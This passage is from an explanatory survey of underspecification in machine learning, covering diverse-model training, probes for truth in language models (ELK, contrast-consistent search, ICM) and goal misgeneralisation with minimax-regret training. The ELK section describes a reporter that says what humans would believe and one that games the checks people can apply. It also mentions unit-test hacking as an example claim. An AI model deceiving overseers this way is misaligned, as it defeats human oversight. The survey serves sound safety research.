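In the joined pictures, the digit and the object both matched the label in training, but only the object did in the test. ERM learned to use the digit, so it did little better than guessing on the test. The last column is more realistic for a developer who has no images from the target domain yet. For the vehicles, the unlabelled pictures in this case showed other things, such as frogs and cats, and most of the gain disappeared. On Camelyon17, about two thirds of the gain remained when the images came from a different unseen hospital.

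Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. For example, if the unlabelled images have a different tint from the training images, the second model can match the first model's predictions on one tint and contradict them on the other. It then meets both requirements without learning any new feature of the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor, which changes its behaviour outside the training data, shows the same kind of compliance failure.

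### Counting the models that fit

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022) use diverse models both to measure underspecification and to reduce it. They define its degree as a ratio of volumes. The denominator is the volume of the set of all models that an architecture can express. The numerator is the volume of the largest subset whose members have low training and validation loss but almost always make different predictions outside the training domain. Nobody can compute this ratio for a real network, so they train several models together under a constraint and see how many can satisfy it.

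The constraint is that the models be independent, meaning that small random changes to an input move their outputs in unrelated ways. For very small changes, this holds when the models' input gradients are at right angles. Training therefore penalises the squared cosine of the angle between them, for every pair of models at every training example:

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

In the original two-weight model, the gradient is the pair of weights. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data and are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3), which fit the data just as well. If the scanner mark reverses in the target domain, these last two models have errors of 4 and 1.78, both worse than the error of 1 from training without the penalty, starting at (0, 0). Independence therefore ensures that the models differ without guaranteeing that any of them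 isolates a useful signal.

Images make this worse because their thousands of pixels allow thousands of directions at right angles to one another. Models can satisfy the penalty by responding to different isolated pixels while giving the same answer on every natural picture. Teney and colleagues prevent this with an *on-manifold* penalty. They first learn from unlabelled images which kinds of variation occur naturally, then penalise the part of each gradient that points in any other direction.

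The number of natural directions also limits how many independent models can exist. When Teney and colleagues trained too many models, the loss of some stayed high while others trained normally. They suggest that the number of models that train successfully indicates how underspecified a task is, but they leave validating this measure to future work.

Their own experiment shows why a developer can't read the count as the number of separate shortcuts. It used collages of four tiles (two with different kinds of digit, one with clothing and one with vehicles), and in training every tile matched the label. That gave four intended ways to do the task, but the method worked well with anything from 4 to 24 models and broke down only beyond the estimated 24 natural directions. With more models, each used a smaller part of the image, so the count depends on how finely the models divide up the image.

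### Combining the selected models

After training, Teney and colleagues drop both penalties and fine-tune each model on masked images. They keep a pixel in a model's images only if that model has the largest gradient there, and otherwise replace it with random values from other images. They then take the two models that score best on labelled data from outside the training domain, merge their masks, and train a new model from scratch on the pixels the merged mask keeps. They repeat the merging two or three times, as long as accuracy rises.

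These are the results on the collages, averaged over four test sets in which a different tile determined the label each time:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, 8 models | 62.5% |
| Independence penalty, 8 models | 63.0% |
| Independence penalty, 1,024 models | 71.9% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, with fine-tuning | 84.8% |
| Both penalties, with fine-tuning and merging | 85.4% |
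| Training on labelled target data | 85.5% |

ERM learned only the simpler of the two kinds of digit and performed at chance on the other three tiles. The full method nearly reached the upper bound, although merging added only 0.6 points to fine-tuning. The scores are for the best model on each test set, chosen using that set's labels, so they show that training produced a good model for each tile but don't show whether a developer could find it.

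On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and fitted 12 new linear classifiers to its features. The best classifier reached 82.5% at the test hospital, against 68.4% for ERM. As in Kirichenko and colleagues' bird networks, the original last layer had evidently given too little weight to useful signals. ERM scored about 12 points lower here than in Pagliardini and colleagues' study, so the two methods' final scores aren't comparable, but each method beat its own baseline by 13 or 14 points.

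### Why held-out performance cannot make the choice

The candidates all have about the same held-out performance, so Teney and colleagues conclude that using it to choose a model for another domain requires a further assumption. They criticise Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, among others, for suggesting that this method is reliable. They accept that it may be a useful rule of thumb, because real data have some regularity, but say that nobody yet knows where it stops working.

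Held-out data did help Lee and colleagues choose λ₁ and λ₂. On the bird photographs, settings that gave high held-out accuracy also tended to give high accuracy in the worst target group. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a badly chosen λ can hurt a network's performance everywhere, including on held-out data. The team still used target labels to choose between two heads that both fit the training data.

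The model that is most accurate in one unfamiliar domain may not be the best in another. Camelyon17 has two sets of images from hospitals outside the training data, and the classifier that did best on one was typically not the best on the other. A small sample of labelled images from the target hospital was a much better guide. Accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. A hospital could reasonably label that many, but Teney and colleagues describe their method as only a partial solution because it then requires labelled target data.

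### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data and the base model

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested when DivDis and D-BAT find at least one good candidate model, assuming that the best one is always chosen afterwards.

How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends on how often the shortcut gives the right label in the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when it never does, because the right model then contradicts the shortcut on every image, as D-BAT's penalty requires. DivDis works best when the shortcut is right half the time, because the right model and the shortcut are then independent. Each method does badly under the other's ideal conditions. On the digits joined to vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the data moved away from a method's best proportion, and tuning the penalty's strength did not make up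 for the loss.

The bird photographs in Lee and colleagues' main test were ideal for DivDis because the unlabelled images came from the balanced validation set. Developers working with other data wouldn't know the proportion of unlabelled images in which the shortcut matches the correct label, because measuring it requires both the correct labels and knowledge of the shortcut. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating this proportion and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable proportion.

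The choice of network and pretraining mattered about as much. Moving from the best option to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No option was best on both datasets tested, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best. Another experiment kept the labelled images the same and changed only the unlabelled ones given to D-BAT. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7%. With another, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%. D-BAT trains its second model to differ from the first, and the two architectures start from different first models.

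Training more candidates did not avoid these problems in experiments by Benoit and colleagues, who found no meaningful improvement when they raised the number from two to five with the second-best networks. On the bird data, worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% for D-BAT and between 48.4% and 51.7% for DivDis. DivDis got worse with far more heads, up to 64.

They also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee that any of the models is accurate. For n target examples with two possible labels, there is always a set of 2n − 1 predictors in which every pair agrees on at most half of the examples and none is right on more than half. In the hospital example, if one patient has only the sign and another has only the mark, n is 2 and the three rules other than the sign rule form such a set. When diverse training succeeds with only two models, the network must already have tended to learn useful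 signals.

### Several hypotheses at test time

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks that keep learning after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts a few of its weights as unlabelled target images arrive, usually to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the predictions are confident. A network can become confident in many ways, so this objective is underspecified too.

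In one experiment, five runs of an existing adaptation method, each with a different seed, used images with an artificial zoom blur. Their final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so picking the most confident network would have been a mistake.

Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the network at once, with a penalty on similar predictions or similar gradients, and average the copies' predictions instead of choosing one copy. On the zoom blur, averaging without a penalty gave 47.2%, and adding the penalty on similar predictions gave 54.8%. The standard deviation over seeds fell from 4.8 points to 0.2. Over all 15 kinds of image damage, the gains were smaller, from 60.6% to 62.2% with averaging alone and to 63.4% with the penalty.

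Averaging suits this problem because the copies make partly different mistakes on a blurred image. It works much less well when the models rely on different signals, as in the two-weight example, and ordinary averaging failed completely on Teney and colleagues' collages.

Averaging also can't help if every copy goes wrong. In a test where the mix of labels changed over time, one unadapted network classified 33.6% of foggy images correctly. Adapting a single copy reduced this to 1.0%, and averaging several copies gave 1.4%. The best diversity penalty that Shamsi and colleagues report for this case raised accuracy to 4.3%, still far below the unadapted network's.

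## Consistency constraints on probes for truth in language models

Diverse training works only if someone can label a few cases from the target domain. For some questions, the labelers can't tell which answer is right.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary case of this kind. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes in camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. However, some plans might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. A predictor that accurately predicts this footage presumably represents the theft somewhere in its internal calculations, and this information is its *latent knowledge*.

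To get at the information, the developers add a *reporter*, a second set of output layers that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and outputs that.

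If people answer every training question correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the developers wanted a reporter's help. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them, so the problem changes from underspecification to a structural conflict between the training objective and the developers' goal.

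### Two penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might favour the direct translator. They rejected any penalty if they could describe a plausible case in which it would fail, even an unlikely one.

One proposal is to penalise complexity, because the direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor.

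The counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the room as atoms or physical fields. The rule that turns these into "there is a diamond on the pedestal" may be long, and it gets longer as the predictor's representation moves further from human concepts. The size of the human simulator stays the same because it depends only on how people reason. Beyond some point, the rule is larger than the human simulator, so the penalty selects the simulator.

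Another proposal is to penalise inconsistency between answers to different inputs. For example, two plans might involve nearly identical actions and footage, but a torn screen reveals the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where the tear is visible is probably simulating a human. The human simulator treats each input separately, so nothing keeps its answers consistent.

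The counterexample here is a reporter that gives whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply. The computation this takes depends mostly on how people reason, so for a large enough predictor it may be less than a direct translator needs to report what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. But they call this argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might let the direct translator use much less computation than a cheating reporter.

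The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later idea of training a reporter whose internal values don't help another model predict what a person will believe. But when people are right, a truthful answer also predicts their belief, so this training could penalize the direct translator too.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned consistency into a training objective for real language models. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's internal values (its activations) as input. It uses no labels and leaves the language model unchanged:

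1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two statements would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true.

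Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

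| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row.

The last two rows give opposite answers but both have a loss of zero, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading had the higher test accuracy. This requires labels, but only to make one choice for the whole test set. They also describe a way that could, in principle, make this choice without labels.

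"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets with six language models. The averages exclude one model because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained more information than CCS recovered. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers.

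Another test began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an encouraging sign that a probe might find the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

### Why any yes-or-no property passes

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy these consistency constraints. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the constraints perfectly.

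Let h be such a property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. It equals 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The proof builds a probe from h:

1. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
2. Then 1 − p⁻ = h, which equals p⁺, so the consistency loss is zero.
3. One of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too.
4. The probe's answer is the average of h and h, which is h.

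The probe answers every question by counting letters, yet it has the lowest possible loss. Twenty questions have 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, more than a million, and all of them have a loss of zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probabilities in between. Given any trained probe and any set of answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. In the table's first row, this changes 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, but the consistency loss stays at 0.01 because the gap between p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ only changes sign.

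The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unintended bias and correct it by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring. With this correction, the confidence loss is 0.01 both before and after the change, so the new probe has the same total loss as the old one but gives the chosen answers.

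The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it, but they do rule out treating a low loss as evidence of truth in itself. The constraint excludes probes that give uncertain or contradictory outputs but doesn't favour any of the others, just as group DRO's objective could not distinguish between networks that had memorised their training images. Which probe training selects then depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

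### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training selects in practice by training probes on three datasets and three language models, with 50 random seeds for each method. They compared CCS with two standard methods that have no consistency constraint. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters.

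In one experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%) for CCS, PCA and k-means. PCA and k-means had learned to distinguish the two added words instead. Many of the CCS probes had too, a substantial number of them with 100% accuracy, but others had not. The CCS probes differed only in their starting weights, so the consistency constraint had left a large spread between runs.

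A more realistic version added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the team had to repeat her opinion several times to get a clear effect. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

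This explanation doesn't apply to another experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

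A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers. The consistency loss may not have contributed much even to the original results. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, and Scott Emmons had calculated that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. This resembles training several diverse models and choosing among them. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a language model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so the researchers expect further consistency requirements to have the same problem.

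*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before training the probe. It sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from the activations in it. If the banana prompts and shed prompts form two clusters, the difference between them largely disappears. The method removes a distracting feature only if the clusters separate the prompts by that feature.

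### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger requirement as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), searches for a set of labels from which the language model can predict each label given all the others. The score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

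P is the probability that the language model assigns to label yᵢ given the other examples in its prompt. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

One of their examples shows what each part excludes. Someone has to mark four claims as true or false:

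- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to mark the four claims true or false. Logic requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four ways. Mutual predictability counts against the two that favour honesty and hacking, or lying and correct code, because no single concept explains either combination. Of the remaining two, the model gives a higher probability to the one that favours honesty and correct code. ICM can therefore choose between opposite answers, a choice that CCS leaves open.

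Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. These are test accuracies in percent:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

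The given labels are reference answers in the first two rows and one person's judgement per example in the last. ICM also nearly matched training on true labels at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, with 79.7% accuracy against 80.5%. People were only about 60% accurate. These results are much better than those of CCS, though the comparison favours ICM because CCS trains only a linear probe.

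The logical checks mattered less than mutual predictability on some tasks. Removing them lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary answers, such as those based on counting letters, as long as the language model doesn't learn the pattern from the examples. But it doesn't exclude other coherent concepts. If every label in the prompt matches Alice's opinion, a capable model can predict the next label from her opinion too. The requirement can also exclude the concept that a developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

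*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as regularisation that favours behaviour with a short description under the pretrained model, which amounts to a complexity penalty. The earlier counterexample therefore still applies, because what people would believe may have a shorter description than the truth.

### Tests with distractions in 2026

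In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is their most prominent feature. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, a relative of ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested probes trained to judge which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with known answers. This is a simple version of training a reporter on easy questions.

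For each maths problem, the methods had to identify which of two solutions was correct. When the prompt also mentioned a professor's opinion, which favoured one solution at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model. Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA in the test with the professor's opinion.

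Asking for the right feature in the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. In a set of political statements, truth was unrelated to whether a statement leaned left or right. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than truth. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions, but these did not reliably solve the other problems.

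Most of the methods also did poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be for a developer looking for rare attacks. The task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which doesn't use those sequences, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer without labels could not have measured how well it worked with either model.

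The developer might have been able to detect such failures from a method's low confidence. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and measuring how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. This share would be close to 100% for a method that was confident only about the maths, and 50% for one that treated both alike. It was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for the task, including some that judged the maths well.

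## Objectives against learning the wrong goal in reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues trained their probes without labels, so it is not very surprising that some learned the wrong feature. But in reinforcement learning, a system can learn the wrong goal even when it gets correct feedback throughout training. The system, or *agent*, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. Training adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its *return*, the total reward with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

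### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the one training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) excludes agents that merely break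 down, such as one that gets stuck when its view is flipped vertically.

The success rate alone can fail to show that an agent learned the wrong goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50% because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

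A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that runs to the right end take the same actions on every training level, so they earn the same reward. Training changes the network only in response to its actions and the rewards that follow, so nothing in these levels favours either goal. Held-out levels from the same generator don't distinguish the two goals either, because the coin is at the right end there too.

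Langosco and colleagues treat this as a case of underspecification, in which the biases of the network and the training method determine the goal the agent learns. Running right appears to be easier to learn than finding the coin. The agents behaved this way with several random seeds, so a developer would not have discovered the problem by comparing repeated runs.

A single agent can learn two different wrong goals, one in its policy and one in its *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy during training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned to value reaching the wall. But when the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, because its policy had learned to move right.

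### Moving the coin

The simplest added specification is to place the coin at random in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that doing so in 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere in a level when the training coins were placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level.

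The same remedy was harder to apply in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

As with the reversed scanner mark, a developer has to notice the misleading signal before applying this remedy.

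### Average return and worst regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied an objective that can find such levels without anyone naming the problem. It uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible return on the same level. For a policy π and a level θ, with expected return V, the regret is

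G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises the average of V over the training levels. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises the largest regret on any level:

minimise over π: max over θ of G(π; θ)

In practice, a second program, the *adversary*, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Group DRO also trains for the worst case, but only over groups that a developer has defined.

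Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. The remaining maze distinguishes the two goals, because an agent that goes to the corner misses the cheese. The table compares three policies. The highest possible return in every maze is 1.

| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
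| Finds the cheese slightly too slowly | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

The corner policy has a higher average return than the slow cheese policy, although it fails completely whenever the cheese is not in the corner. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it could produce any of the three policies. If training instead stops once the worst regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, it could produce any of them except the corner policy.

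Ordinary training rarely includes levels that separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. If one level in a thousand does so, a batch of 256 levels has only a 23% chance of containing one. Suppose the agent goes to the corner and the adversary measures its regret on 10,000 random levels. About ten of them separate the goals and have a regret of 1, while the others have a regret of 0. If the adversary keeps the 20 levels with the highest regret, about half of the levels the agent trains on next will separate the goals. Once the agent learns to find the cheese, the regret on these levels falls and the adversary selects others.

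An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret would choose impossible levels. If walls block off the cheese, every policy has a return of 0, and the agent can learn nothing. A regret-maximising adversary avoids such levels because no policy could do better, which makes the regret 0 too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised return. In most settings, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

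### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each objective. They call the unintended goal the *proxy goal*. A level separates the goals if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal but fall more than C short of the best return for the true goal. On the other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. The share of separating levels is α in training and β, which is larger, in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and ε is how far from the optimum training may stop.

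The first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can return a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-separating levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it could lose more than half of the maximum return in deployment. The theorem shows only that this policy satisfies the objective, not how likely training is to find it.

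According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the value of β. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally on every level. The smallest possible worst regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
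3. The deployment levels come from the space that the adversary searched, so the average regret on them is also at most ε.

The proof never uses the proxy goal, and the guarantee follows almost directly from the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels must satisfy the minimax regret condition. A given ε is a much stricter requirement on worst-case regret than on average loss, because a small average loss still allows complete failure on a few levels. The practical difficulty is reaching a low worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound weakens to ε + η.

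The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent may open only one door. It can do no better than guess, which gives a regret of 0.5 on each level. A policy can then have a regret of up to 0.5 on every other level without raising the worst case. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how learning then stagnates because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall further. The paper proposes a refined objective.

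### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the proxy goal was the top left corner, where the cheese usually was. In the second, it was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for the chests. Collecting every key was a good strategy in ordinary levels, which had 3 keys and 10 chests, but wasted time in separating levels, which had 10 keys and 3 chests.

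They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100%. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix. The team compared it with two kinds of adversary:

- *Robust prioritised level replay* estimates regret on randomly drawn levels and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
- *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could copy a separating level with different walls, but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

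Agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the proxy goal until the two goals differed in about 10% of levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when the share was 1%, and some worked at lower shares. When ACCEL could calculate the exact regret, it was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long as ordinary training in the two cheese mazes, because they had to play extra levels to estimate regret. In the dish maze, extending ordinary training beyond the standard 200 million steps eventually helped when 0.1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. When fewer levels did, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

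The size of the advantage also depended on how easy the proxy goal was to learn. The team had given the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's to encourage it to follow the dish. With one copy of each, all methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even when separating levels were rare.

These results are good evidence that searching for regret can amplify a rare training signal. They are weaker evidence about transfer to an unfamiliar setting, because the test levels came from the same generator as the separating levels in training.

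### Where the methods fell short

Every regret-based method failed when no training level separated the goals and the method's adversary could not create one. ACCEL worked even when it started from ordinary levels alone, once it was allowed to make changes that moved the cheese or altered the numbers of keys and chests. Some agents that did well on average still failed to reach the cheese at certain positions in the maze.

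The larger practical problem is estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this in their small mazes, though for the keys and chests they had to check 21,600 collection orders per level. Exact regret is intractable in complex environments, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains, so practical methods use substitutes.

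One substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests and still opens one, the estimate is zero, although an optimal agent would open all three. In the key maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Its adversary did not increase the share of separating levels, apparently because the agent rarely did well on them by chance.

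PAIRED, a 2020 method described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), trains a second agent and estimates regret from the gap between the two agents' scores. This can fail in a similar way, because the gap on a separating level is zero if both agents go to the corner. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that current regret estimates are still not good enough to identify the most difficult levels.

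### Finding separating levels and rewarding them correctly

Minimax regret needs no prior knowledge of the proxy goal, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the adversary's search space includes levels that separate the proxy goal from the intended one, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If a CoinRun generator can only place coins at the right end, an agent that always runs right has zero regret on every level. The developer then needs other information, such as the few target labels used to choose among diverse models.

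The second assumption is harder to check, because developers usually test a reward function on common situations. A regret-maximising adversary can amplify the effect of whatever the reward function specifies on rare levels, including its mistakes. If a programming error rewarded the wrong outcome on one level in a thousand, it would have little effect on ordinary training, but the adversary would find those levels and train the agent on them repeatedly.

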